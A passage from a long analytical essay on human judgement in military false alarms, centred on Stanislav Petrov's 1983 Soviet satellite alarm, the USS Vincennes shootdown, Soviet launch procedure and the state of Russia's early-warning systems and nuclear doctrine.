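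The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded an airliner climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew in the dark, noisy command centre believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed. One operator had reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. Another man had checked a list of commercial flights but missed this one, which was running late. The crew called the aircraft repeatedly and got no answer, but most of the calls went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. At least one officer warned that it might be a commercial flight.

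Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that the equipment worked properly and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. The crew had heard that an attack was possible that weekend and that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, and they were already in a gun battle. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, they fitted later information to that belief, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The inquiry also suggested that the military code might have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport.

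The crew's expectations were understandable. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the frigate's crew failed to defend it. The experiments on rare targets help explain what happened on the *Vincennes*, where the bias ran in the opposite direction. People need less evidence to call something a threat when they expect threats to be common, as *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes. Officers in a battle may therefore accept a weak signal they would have dismissed the day before.

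The system's design could also explain the mistake, and the inquiry had no way to measure stress. The main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude figures on a small screen. Later analysts have also pointed out that the system changed the airliner's track number and gave its old number to another aircraft, which was descending. On this account, a calm crew could have made the same mistake, because an officer who asked about the old number could have received accurate information about the other aircraft.

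The frigate USS *Sides* was less than 20 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged it was not a threat. His ship was in less immediate danger than the *Vincennes*, but it also had different displays, a different crew and a different commander, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stress. It does show that an officer could judge the aircraft correctly from the available information in the same few minutes.

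### How the Navy tried to prevent another mistake

After the shootdown, the Navy paid for a long research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected much of its work in *Making Decisions under Stress* (1998). Researchers interviewed naval officers about real incidents and found that the officers seldom listed options and compared them. They mostly worked out what kind of situation they were in, and the response then seemed obvious. This is fast and often works well, but choosing carefully between responses won't help an officer who has misread the situation.

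The programme therefore tried to improve how crews read a situation. Some researchers taught officers to look for evidence that did not fit their explanation and to ask what else could account for it. Others built displays that showed an aircraft's recent movements and the evidence for and against its being hostile. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams of naval officers to notice rising stress and to change how they communicated, for example by having the leader give short, regular summaries. In simulated battles, these teams did better than teams without the training.

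Much of this could apply to a missile-warning crew, which also has minutes to interpret an ambiguous track. But the captain of the *Vincennes* thought an aircraft was about to attack his own ship, and he had the authority to fire, which a warning officer lacks. The officers in the Navy's simulators also knew nobody would die if they were wrong. No ethical experiment can make volunteers believe their country is under nuclear attack, so the only direct evidence of how people think in those minutes comes from officers who have been through a false alarm.

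## Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov described the false alarm of 26 September 1983 to reporters for almost twenty years. He consistently said that he received a computer warning of incoming American missiles, doubted it and told his superiors that the alarm was false. His accounts vary more on how frightened he was, how calm his staff were and why he decided as he did. The earliest widely cited interviews date from 1998 and 1999, fifteen years after the event, so he was relying on memory, and he had told the story many times before he gave the later ones.

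### The station and its satellites

Petrov was an engineer who had just turned 44. After graduating from a military engineering academy in Kiev in 1972, he joined the Air Defence Forces and went to work on the new early-warning system. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, so he spent most of his time refining the system's software, but he also took regular 12-hour shifts in the command centre. Libak's *Nuclear War* (2004), a profile for the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen, reports that he was standing in for a friend on the night of the alarm and that he had written the instructions for the technical staff. His knowledge of the system put him in a much better position than most duty officers to doubt the computer.

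The centre stood in a forest south of Moscow, at a secret site called Serpukhov-15 that officially housed an observatory. Petrov told Libak that he sat on the second floor behind thick safety glass, looking down into an operations room with illuminated maps of the Soviet Union and the United States on its back wall. He had a crew of about 100. Many articles describe the centre as an underground bunker.

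He had watched many real American launches from there, all of them tests or space flights. A rising rocket appeared on the monitors as a bright funnel that grew longer until it vanished behind the curve of the Earth. GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) recounts a 2016 interview in which he said his crew came to think of the Americans as "the other team" in a sport. He also remembered the shifts as tedious, much as American missileers remembered theirs.

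The satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Engineers had worked on it since the early 1970s, but the military formally accepted it only in December 1982. Podvig counts seven working satellites in September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), an earlier article he co-wrote, refers to nine. Seven is probably the better figure, because it is his more recent count and covers only operational satellites.

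Each satellite followed an elongated orbit and took its turn watching the American missile fields while far from the Earth. It looked for the infrared light of a rocket's exhaust. Sunlight reflected from land and cloud also contains infrared light, and an observer looking straight down would see a great deal of it. The Soviet designers therefore had the satellites view the United States at a grazing angle, so that the country appeared as a thin line at the edge of the globe. Light from the ground then had to cross a long stretch of air, which absorbed much of it, but a rocket that had climbed above most of the air would still shine brightly.

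A computer called the M-10 processed the data and determined without human help whether they showed a launch. Operators could also look at the picture from the sensors, but the designers were proud that the assessment came from a machine.

### The alarm

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red word lit up on a panel. Most reporters translate the word as "launch", but Libak translates it as "start". Nothing at Petrov's post could launch a missile, although Lebedev (2004), in *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized*, describes a red button that Petrov could have pushed to start a retaliatory strike. "Start" is also an ordinary Russian word for a rocket's lift-off, so the word on the panel almost certainly referred to an American launch.

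The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the siren sounded again a minute later for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. The warning changed from "launch" to "missile attack". The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* reports five more launches after the first, or six in total, but nearly all other accounts give five.

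The first alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, so Petrov could not have kept it secret. Podvig thinks it probably continued up to the General Staff. Petrov told Libak that he grabbed the encrypted telephone to his immediate superior, who had already received the same report, and stuttered, "This is insane." His superior replied, "I can see it; take it easy; do your job."

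His crew then checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. This made the alarm more believable, although a check for broken parts would not reveal that a program working as written had misread the light. The operators watching the satellite picture saw no missiles. Petrov looked for the funnel of flame he knew from real launches but did not see it.

Petrov telephoned again and reported that the alarm was false. GBH puts the time this took at five minutes and Russia Matters at ten, while Libak writes that Petrov and his crew had eight to ten minutes to decide. Petrov told the BBC that no rule set a limit, but that everyone knew each second of delay took time away from the leadership. He then had to wait. After 23 minutes, he said, he realised that nothing had happened and that he would already have known if the strike had been real.

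Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, but many retellings leave out his telephone calls. The BBC article first states that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and later that he called army headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", though they also infer from his account that the General Staff was calling him for more information. GBH says he recorded a malfunction instead of warning the chain of command. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because he did decline to report an attack. But the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), which carries an Associated Press interview, says he told his commander that the system was giving false information, and so do Libak and Podvig. According to the Sun Journal (2004), he held an intercom and a telephone throughout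 so that he could talk to both his crew and his superiors.

It is less clear whether he broke the rules. He told the BBC that the protocol required a decision based on the computer's readings, and the BBC calls what he did a dereliction of duty. But his job included judging whether an alarm was real, and the investigators who later reviewed his conduct reprimanded him for his paperwork. His superiors could have brought a far more serious charge if they had regarded his decision as disobedience.

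### What the satellite probably saw

The Soviet military set up a high-level commission that answered to the Minister of Defence. According to Podvig, who cites a Soviet general's memoirs, the commission found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. This secondhand account is the closest thing to an official explanation.

The familiar explanation, that sunlight bounced off clouds, rests partly on inference. Forden and colleagues calculated that when the alarm sounded, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, near the top of its orbit. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have met the sun. They call the rest of their explanation a guess. If there were high clouds over Malmstrom, little air would have lain above them to absorb the light. Clouds normally scatter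 sunlight in every direction, but at the right angle they can reflect far more of it one way, as a wet road does when the sun is low. The satellite's grazing view, which was supposed to keep sunlight out, would then have let in a burst of it. Different clouds catching the light in turn would explain why the false launches appeared one after another.

This fits the commission's finding, since sunlight would explain why the sensor registered something bright and the software error would explain why the computer took it for a rocket. Petrov also blamed the sun. He told Libak that American territory could behave like a mirror under rare conditions, and he told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that it was as if a child had been playing with a vanity mirror. He said he and his colleagues had discovered this in a six-month investigation. He may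 well have learned it from the Soviet reports, but both interviews came after Forden and colleagues published, so they are not clearly independent support.

The reported time of the alarm is hard to reconcile with the published description of the satellite's alignment with the sun. Just after midnight in Moscow it is early afternoon in Montana, and in late September the sun there is then between 35 and 40 degrees above the horizon. A satellite looking at Malmstrom along the edge of the Earth could not have had the sun directly behind the missile field. Petrov told Libak that just before midnight he had noticed on the monitor the line between day and night crossing the United States, but it could not have been there at that hour. Either the alarm came several hours later than everyone remembers, or the alignment was much looser than the published description. High cloud could still have reflected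 enough sunlight into the sensor, so the general explanation remains the most likely one, although the exact geometry is doubtful.

Petrov's memory of the map is also hard to accept. He told Libak that the light marking the launch was at a base on the east coast, but the United States kept its Minuteman missiles on the Great Plains. The rockets he had often seen leaving the east coast came from Cape Canaveral, and he may have merged his memory of those launches with his memory of the alarm.

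A third explanation is faulty hardware. Sun Journal reports that computer assembly technicians in Moldova were blamed and that satellite assembly then moved to Ukraine. This could be true alongside a software fault, or officials could have been looking for someone far from Moscow to accuse. The changes the Soviet Union made afterwards are more informative. Programmers rewrote the software to filter out reflections, according to Russia Matters. The next year the Soviet Union also appears to have begun using a satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. It viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so a reflection that reached one satellite would not reach the other. Engineers would probably not have needed this backup if they had thought a bad component was the only cause.

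### Why he called it false

Petrov gave several reasons over the years, and they were not equally good.

The reason he repeated most was the number of missiles. His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could not disarm the Soviet Union. He told Libak that when he saw the first launch, he thought that a single missile was not a nuclear war. This was a sensible inference, but it depended on the weather. According to Forden and colleagues, each false launch came from a patch of cloud, so a sky with more such patches might have produced dozens, and he would have lost his best reason to doubt the same faulty computer.

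It is less clear how much Petrov distrusted the system. Oko had been in service for nine months, and Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union had rushed it. Podvig lists its doubtful reliability among the things Petrov weighed, and notes that false alarms were known to happen. But Petrov told Shuster that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms, and he told Libak that nothing like this had happened before outside an exercise. Perhaps he distrusted the system because he knew its faults as an engineer, but had never seen it fail so badly.

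He also told the BBC that the alert looked too good. A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking before the computer would confirm it, and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. His doubt was unusual, since most people become more confident as more checks agree, but it makes sense for someone who had worked on the software and had an idea of how often a real signal would come through so cleanly.

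The missing flame was the strongest evidence he had that night. The picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, so it could not expose every kind of fault, but people judged it separately from the computer. Reports of what else he checked disagree. The BBC reports that "satellite radar operators" told him they had registered no missiles, which may be a garbled reference to the staff watching the picture. GBH reports that he consulted other satellites, which seemed to confirm the strike. The other accounts don't mention this, and if true, it would be hard to explain by a reflection that depended on one satellite's position.

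The Associated Press and Russia Matters add that ground radar showed no attack, and that this influenced Petrov. It should have influenced him very little, because he made his decision well before the radars could have detected any missiles. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile that takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so they would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes or so even if missiles were coming. They could have confirmed that he was right only after he had decided, while he was waiting.

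Finally, he didn't believe that the Americans would attack. They had no missile defence, so they would lose at least half their own population if they did. He told Libak he had thought that nobody, even in America, was "that big an idiot", though his training had encouraged him to think that the United States might easily attack. Tensions were also high that month. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and NATO was preparing to put new missiles in West Germany. Podvig nevertheless includes among his reasons that an attack without warning seemed unlikely even then.

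Petrov sometimes gave none of these reasons. David Hoffman's February 1999 interview with him for The Washington Post was headlined *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut*, and in 2016 Petrov again insisted that he had gone more by feeling than logic. He had spent years on the software, so his feeling could have rested on real knowledge without his going through a list of arguments in five minutes. The tidy list of reasons may have come partly from interviewers asking him to explain something he had done quickly.

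### What he remembered feeling

These are the main things he told interviewers about his state of mind and his staff.

| Year | Source | Body and feelings | Staff | Certainty and motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Libak | "Adrenalin shock"; stuttered on the telephone | Not described | Gave the Americans the benefit of the doubt |
| 2004 | The Christian Science Monitor | Unsteady legs, trembling hands; his armchair became "a hot frying pan" | Not described | Every second counted |
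| 2013 | BBC | Sat for a few seconds unable to move; the hot frying pan again; relief after 23 minutes | Professional soldiers who would have reported an attack | 50–50; never sure |
| 2015 | Los Angeles Times | "Really taken aback" | "Close to panic" | 50–50; no time to think about starting a world war |
| 2015 | Shuster | Not described | Not described | 50–50; did not want to start a world war |
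| 2016 | GBH | Five minutes "beyond emotion" | Jolted but not panicked | Gut feeling; would not be the cause of a world war |

The physical signs are typical of acute stress. Petrov mentioned the frying pan in interviews nine years apart, which could mean that the memory was vivid or that he had found a phrase he liked. In 2004 he described telephoning immediately, but in 2013 he described freezing. Both accounts would fit if he froze for a few seconds and then called, although he told the BBC that he could not make himself pick up the telephone.

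His descriptions of the staff conflict more directly. In 2015 he told the Associated Press that the others were all looking at him in confusion, and that he realised that if panic set in, "then it's all over". A year later he insisted that they had been trained for this and had not panicked. Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, drawing on Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, that the team did begin to panic. Hoffman interviewed Petrov for that book in January 2006, so the panic was part of Petrov's story well before 2015. He may have softened it later out of loyalty to his crew. Nearly everything in print about the mood in the room comes from Petrov, and one of the other hundred people there might have remembered his behaviour differently too.

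Petrov's account of his motive changed during 2015. That summer he told Shuster that he had not wanted to be responsible for a third world war. In September he told the Associated Press that he'd had no time for such thoughts, because he had to decide how reliable the computer was. In *The Man Who Saved the World*, a 2014 film about him, he speaks of not wanting to set off a nuclear war, but he suggested to the Associated Press that this was mostly poetic licence. Yet in 2016 he again gave that motive as his own. The account he gave the Associated Press is more credible, partly because it contradicted a film that flattered him, and partly because he and his crew are recorded as having checked the computer.

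Petrov consistently said he had not been sure the alarm was false. He told the BBC, the Associated Press and Shuster that the odds were 50–50. He can't have measured those odds, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. But his answers do mean that he reported a false alarm to his superiors with more confidence than he felt.

In the experiments described earlier, threatened people tended to settle on an answer before looking at the alternatives. If his account is right, Petrov did look for alternatives, but he could not shorten the long wait that followed. By the time anyone asked him about that night, though, he knew how it had ended, and people who know the outcome tend to remember their reasoning as more orderly than it was. Nobody recorded his pulse, his words or the exact times, and his own log was incomplete.

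### Praise, then a reprimand

Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, came to the centre the morning after the alarm. By Petrov's account, Votintsev praised him and promised to recommend him for a medal, but the Associated Press wrote that his commanding officer did not support him at the time. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov ordered an inquiry, and its members pressed Petrov on why he had not logged events as they happened. He had been holding the intercom and the telephone. He received a reprimand for the gaps in the log, and he never got the medal.

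Petrov believed that the inquiry wanted a scapegoat. Rewarding him would have meant admitting that the system had failed, and then, as he said in 2004, "someone would have had to take the rap", most likely including the influential scientists who had designed it. His explanation is plausible, but the designers did not escape blame entirely. N. G. Zavalii's semi-official history of the warning forces, published in 2003, mentions a "stern conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer.

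What happened to him next is less certain. A BBC television interview from October 1998 is the usual source for reports that his superiors moved him to a less sensitive post and that he had a nervous breakdown. Sun Journal reports that he was not promoted again, but also that he denied being persecuted by his superiors and said he had kept working command shifts. He told a Russian interviewer that nobody had forced him out of the army. Libak's profile, which discusses his health and poverty at length, does not mention a breakdown. He may have had one and preferred not to discuss it. If so, the alarm, the inquiry or his wife's illness could have caused it, and no published medical evidence shows which did.

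Petrov left the military in 1984. Libak says he left because his wife had a brain tumour, and that he then worked for "a couple of years" at Kometa, the organisation that had developed the warning system. According to the Sun Journal, he moved to technical work on satellites in 1984 and did not retire to care for her until 1993. She died in 1997, which fits the later date better, although she could have been ill more than once. He had to borrow money to bury her, and he worked as a security guard on a building site to repay it.

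When Libak visited Petrov in March 2004, Petrov was living with his son in a dirty flat in Fryazino, near Moscow, on a pension of less than $200 a month. His feet were swollen, he had not been outside for weeks, and there were empty vodka bottles around the room. Illness, the loss of his wife and the poverty common among Russian pensioners could explain his condition without the false alarm, and he never told Libak that the alarm had ruined his life.

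### How the story came out

Petrov kept silent for ten years. He told the BBC that he had thought the system's failure shameful for the Soviet army, and in the 2014 film he says that his wife knew nothing about it for a decade. Votintsev made the alarm public in Russia by 1993. Podvig cites a series of articles that Votintsev published that year in a Russian military history journal, and Russia Matters also gives the early 1990s. Some accounts instead date the disclosure to memoirs that appeared in 1998, which is probably when foreign reporters began to take an interest.

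Zavalii's history places the alarm in July 1983, probably by mistake, since Petrov's interviews and Podvig's reconstruction both give 26 September. Still, the discrepancy shows how weak the written record is. No one has published the duty log or the commission's report, and either could settle the date, the hour and the order of the telephone calls.

Petrov's fame came late and mostly from abroad. An American-based peace group gave him an award and $1,000 in 2004, and he went to New York to receive a second award at the United Nations in 2006. In 2013 he won the Dresden Peace Prize, worth €25,000. A photograph accompanying the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* shows him with a ranger at the Delta One museum in May 2007. In his 2016 interview, he described going down into an American nuclear site, probably this one, and recognising the lights and controls at once. "I felt just like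 I was home," he said. He died on 19 May 2017, but the news did not spread until September.

Petrov usually denied being a hero. "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism," he said in 2004. When Shuster raised the subject in 2015, Petrov said "Nonsense!" and added that he had only been doing his job. He also denied being a pacifist, an idea he thought absurd for a soldier. Podvig, who doubts that the alarm nearly led to war, still told Korducki that it took "courage and guts" to contradict a computer system that the Soviet military was so proud of.

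Petrov was less modest about whether it mattered that he was the one on duty. In 2004 he told Libak that nobody else had been in his position, so it was hard to know whether others would have acted differently. By 2013 he was sure that it had mattered. He told the BBC that he alone on his team had a civilian education, that his colleagues were soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". The claim about his education seems inconsistent with his degree from a military academy, though he may have meant that he thought like an engineer. His colleagues never had to make the decision, and the superior who told him to take it easy and do his job does not sound as if he was about to report an attack.

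## Whether the 1983 false alarm could have led to war

Petrov's superiors had already seen the alarm when he telephoned, and people far above them would have decided whether to retaliate. Whether he prevented a war therefore depends on what those people would have done if he had reported the attack as real. Bruce Blair called the alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war, while Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. They disagree mainly about whether Soviet leaders would have launched missiles before anything had exploded on Soviet soil.

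### The case for a near-disaster

Blair argued that by September 1983 the whole Soviet system, not just its leaders, expected an American attack and was ready to respond quickly. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, emphasised how deeply the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, distrusted the Americans. Kalugin thought the danger was that leaders who expected an attack would decide to strike first. Andropov was also seriously ill with kidney disease and died in February 1984.

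A sick and suspicious man might thus have had to decide in a few minutes. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) calls launching on an alert the riskiest scenario, because a malfunction could set off a global catastrophe.

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared an attack. In May 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the head of the KGB, Andropov, told senior KGB officers that the United States was secretly preparing one. In an operation called RYaN, Soviet agents abroad began watching the people who would decide on an attack or help prepare it. American forces gave Soviet leaders more reason to worry by flying bombers straight at Soviet airspace and turning away at the last moment. In April 1983 about 40 ships and 300 aircraft took part in an exercise in the North Pacific, and American fighters flew over a Soviet base in the Kuril Islands.

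Historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack. They argue mostly about Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Declassified American documents suggest that some Soviet commanders thought it might be cover for a real attack, and that one air army began loading nuclear warheads onto its aircraft. Other scholars doubt that the leadership expected an attack that month. The RYaN reports can't settle this, because Moscow had told its agents what to look for. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, recalled that his colleagues passed on alarming signs they did not believe in. Even if Soviet leaders did fear an attack, we could not infer from that how officers on a night shift would treat an alarm from a new satellite system.

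### How an alarm could become a launch order

Podvig's answer to Blair rests on Soviet procedure. In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig reconstructs the steps between an alarm and a launch as follows:

1. The computer at Petrov's centre raised an alarm and graded it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. The command post of the early-warning army assessed the alarm. This army ran the warning radars as well as the satellites.
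3. The main command centre of the Air Defence Forces received the alarm and the army's assessment, and passed any warning to the General Staff.
4. Officers at the General Staff's command centre checked that the alarm was valid. The duty officer then called the country's leaders on a secure network.
5. The General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff conferred. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command, which made the forces able to receive a launch order but did not launch anything.
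6. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
7. The leaders could then order a launch, or choose not to.

Nobody has reliable information about exactly who had to join the call, but Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

Some alarms went up the chain of command automatically, and the first one on Petrov's shift probably reached the General Staff before he had said anything. If he had then confirmed the attack, officers at three higher command centres could still have rejected it. On this account, even if they had all believed it, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions, which would not have come.

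The preliminary command authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. The reserve post could send its orders through Perimeter, a system of rockets that would transmit them directly to the missile silos. Soviet planners discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but, according to Podvig, never adopted it, though Western writers often describe the arrangement as automatic and call it the "Dead Hand". The reserve post also had to confirm nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, so a false alarm alone could not have caused it to order one.

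The Soviet Union had reasons to wait. It had no radars close to the United States comparable to the American ones in Greenland and Britain, so its leaders would have had very little time to decide before the first warheads landed. They also did not need most of their missiles to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) adds that planners expected hours or days of rising tension before a nuclear war, which would give them time to ready their forces.

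Western analysts had reached the opposite conclusion from the hardware. In the 1970s the Soviet Union put many of its warheads on land-based missiles in fixed silos, which an American attack could destroy. These missiles seemed useful only to a country that meant to fire first or on warning. The Soviet Union was also finishing its early-warning system around then, which appeared to confirm the theory. Podvig's reading is more convincing because it draws on people who worked on the Soviet forces, though only a few.

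### Earlier Soviet alarms

On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show him how it worked, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Another false alarm followed in March 1979, when the system treated the path of an American missile, which staff were using for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure.

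These cases support Podvig's view, because alarms reached the top without anyone preparing to retaliate. He adds that this happened fairly regularly, and that operators knew the equipment was unreliable and tended to treat odd signals as faults. If so, Petrov may have been wrong to think that his colleagues would have reported an attack.

But the 1978 case is only partly reassuring, because the alarm lasted until seven minutes before the supposed impact even though the commander knew he was running an exercise and could explain the mistake. By then, a country that launched on warning might already have given the order. In 1983 the fault lay in software that had just passed a check, so nobody could tell the General Staff what had gone wrong. The high-level inquiry that followed also suggests that the military did not regard the false alarm as a routine error.

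In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty of the missile forces' command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert, a lower step than the preliminary command. Only one centre, in charge of a single division, obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure.

Nearly everyone judged the alarm correctly, but it is hard to say whether that is reassuring, because the safeguard was the officers' willingness to disbelieve a machine. Petrov's admirers praise him for the same willingness, so this supports the claim that human judgement mattered, though it weakens the claim that he was unique. It also means that Soviet planners couldn't be sure their missile crews would obey a genuine alert that came without a prior crisis.

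### Whether the procedure would have held

Podvig's account of the launch procedure relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on nuclear command and published a book about it, and Gennady Khromov, whose notes on Soviet launch policy appear earlier. Both were well placed to know, but the orders and logs that would confirm their accounts are not public. Podvig writes that there is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but the available record is very limited. His outline also combines arrangements from different years, including Perimeter, which went on duty only in about 1985.

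Podvig's view has shifted. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space Based Early Warning System* (1994), he described early-warning satellites as vital to a kind of strike that was the basis of deterrence. He also thought that satellite warning left enough time, in theory, to launch vulnerable missiles "out from under an attack", which he now considers extremely risky for the Soviet Union. Part of the difference is vocabulary, because the Russian term he used for the strike, *otvetno-vstrechny*, is often translated as launch on warning, but Khromov used it for launch under attack.

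The same confusion makes it hard to weigh other Russian testimony. Vladimir Dvorkin (2015), a retired general who led a research institute of the missile forces, treats launch on warning as a real option. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, he counts it among the three kinds of strike that emerged from the Cold War, and urges the Russian and American presidents to abandon it and stop practising it. This is good evidence that officers planned for some kind of quick launch, but it doesn't show that in 1983 the Soviet Union would have fired before the first explosion.

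Soviet leaders could also have broken their policy of waiting for explosions before launching. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch based on warning alone. The leaders would still have had to send the preliminary command first, but they could apparently then have ordered a launch without waiting. The retaliation procedure does even less to address Kalugin's worry, because a government that decided to strike first would not be following it. Podvig replies that the Soviet Union had neither the ability nor a plan to carry out a first strike against American strategic forces. That is a good reason for calm leaders to hold back, but it might not have restrained the frightened leaders Kalugin was worried about.

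The radars would have helped the higher command posts, though perhaps only to a limited extent. Podvig notes that the radar network of that period did not cover missiles approaching from the north and north-west. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) concludes that the warning system could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for single launches. Empty radar screens would therefore have been strong evidence against an all-out attack and weaker evidence against five missiles. But five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate, so the leaders would have had little reason to hurry.

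A confirmed alarm could also have done harm later. If the leaders had sent the preliminary command and no attack had followed, they might have concluded that the system was faulty and trusted it less, or decided that they had been lucky and kept their forces at higher readiness. American intelligence might have noticed the higher readiness and responded. Able Archer began six weeks after the alarm, and leaders who had already come that close to retaliating could have read the exercise very differently. This is speculation, but Podvig's sequence does not rule it out, because it covers only the half-hour after an alarm.

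### What Petrov deserves credit for

Nobody disputes that Petrov judged the alarm correctly. He also acted bravely, because he contradicted the computer without being sure he was right, and he could not know what his superiors would do with his answer.

The claim that Petrov prevented a war is much harder to support. It requires that another officer would have confirmed the alarm, that the higher command centres would have believed him, and that the leaders would have launched missiles without waiting for an explosion. If, purely for illustration, the first had a chance of one in two, the second a chance of one in ten given the first, and the third a chance of one in a hundred given the first two, the chance of war would have been 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 2,000.

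If those invented numbers were right, Podvig would be correct that war was extremely unlikely, but Petrov's answer would still have mattered a great deal, because a one-in-2,000 chance of a war that kills 200 million people is an expected loss of 100,000 lives. The fear that Blair and Kalugin described would raise both the second and third chances, so the true figure could be far higher. It could also be close to zero if Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions whatever they were told. The evidence favours Podvig's account of the procedure, but nobody can say with confidence how closely the leaders would have followed it.

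### A false alarm in Russia today

Russia has since written launch on warning into its public doctrine. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use if Russia received "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. The 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other means of air and space attack. Podvig points out that it doesn't explicitly require the attacking weapons to be nuclear. TRT World's *What is new about Russia's 'new nuclear doctrine'?* reports that the 2024 text also changed the general condition for nuclear use, from a threat to the existence of the state to a threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

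The wording may be partly a bluff. Podvig suggests that Russia wants to make an attacker less certain, and that its commanders may still follow something close to the Soviet procedure, since the reasons for it have not changed. But an officer who passed on a false alarm today could not be sure that anyone would wait for explosions before retaliating.

Ta Nea's *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, argued in a law journal that the principles of Russia's nuclear doctrine in effect permit a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He also admitted that the doctrine does not directly provide for one, according to *кремль знову заговорив про ядерну зброю після заяви Кушнера*.

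Russia's radars are much better than they were. In 2003 Podvig thought it safe to assume that the country would never have a radar network able to give it early warning. The status page *Early warning* now lists working newer Voronezh radars at eight sites. Ukrainian drones hit the Armavir site in May 2024. The page lists both radars there as operational, but there is no public confirmation that both have recovered.

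The condition of the satellites is uncertain. Russia planned ten Tundra satellites, which replaced Oko, and has launched six since 2015. The system needs at least four, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). On 28 December 2025 Podvig wrote that only one appeared to be operational. Four days later, after colleagues questioned his conclusion, he accepted that he might have been too hasty.

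He had noticed that the satellites were no longer making their usual orbit corrections. Oko satellites had to hold their positions precisely to keep their grazing view, but Tundra satellites can apparently pick out a rocket against the Earth, so they may be able to drift further. Four of them began shifting west at the same time in September 2025, which looks more like a planned move than four breakdowns. *Early warning* says those four may have been working as of January 2026. *Blog archive*, the index of Podvig's posts, shows no newer assessment of them as of early December 2026.

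Podvig thinks the loss of satellites would hurt Russia less than it would hurt the United States, according to Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän ydinohjusten varoitusjärjestelmä kiertoradalla ei enää toimi*. A source quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian nuclear missile detection capability limited by satellite launch delays* claimed that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before radars do. That can't be right for a missile from Montana, which Russian radars couldn't detect for roughly the first half of its flight, but it might be true of one fired from a submarine close to Russia.

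A country that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating can manage without early-warning satellites. Russia had none in operation for almost four months in 2001, after a fire at the control centre. If its leaders now intend to launch on warning, they would have about 15 minutes with radar alone to identify an attack from the American plains, confer and send the order. They would also have no second kind of sensor to reveal a mistake.

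## Other false alarms and crises, and how staff behaved in them

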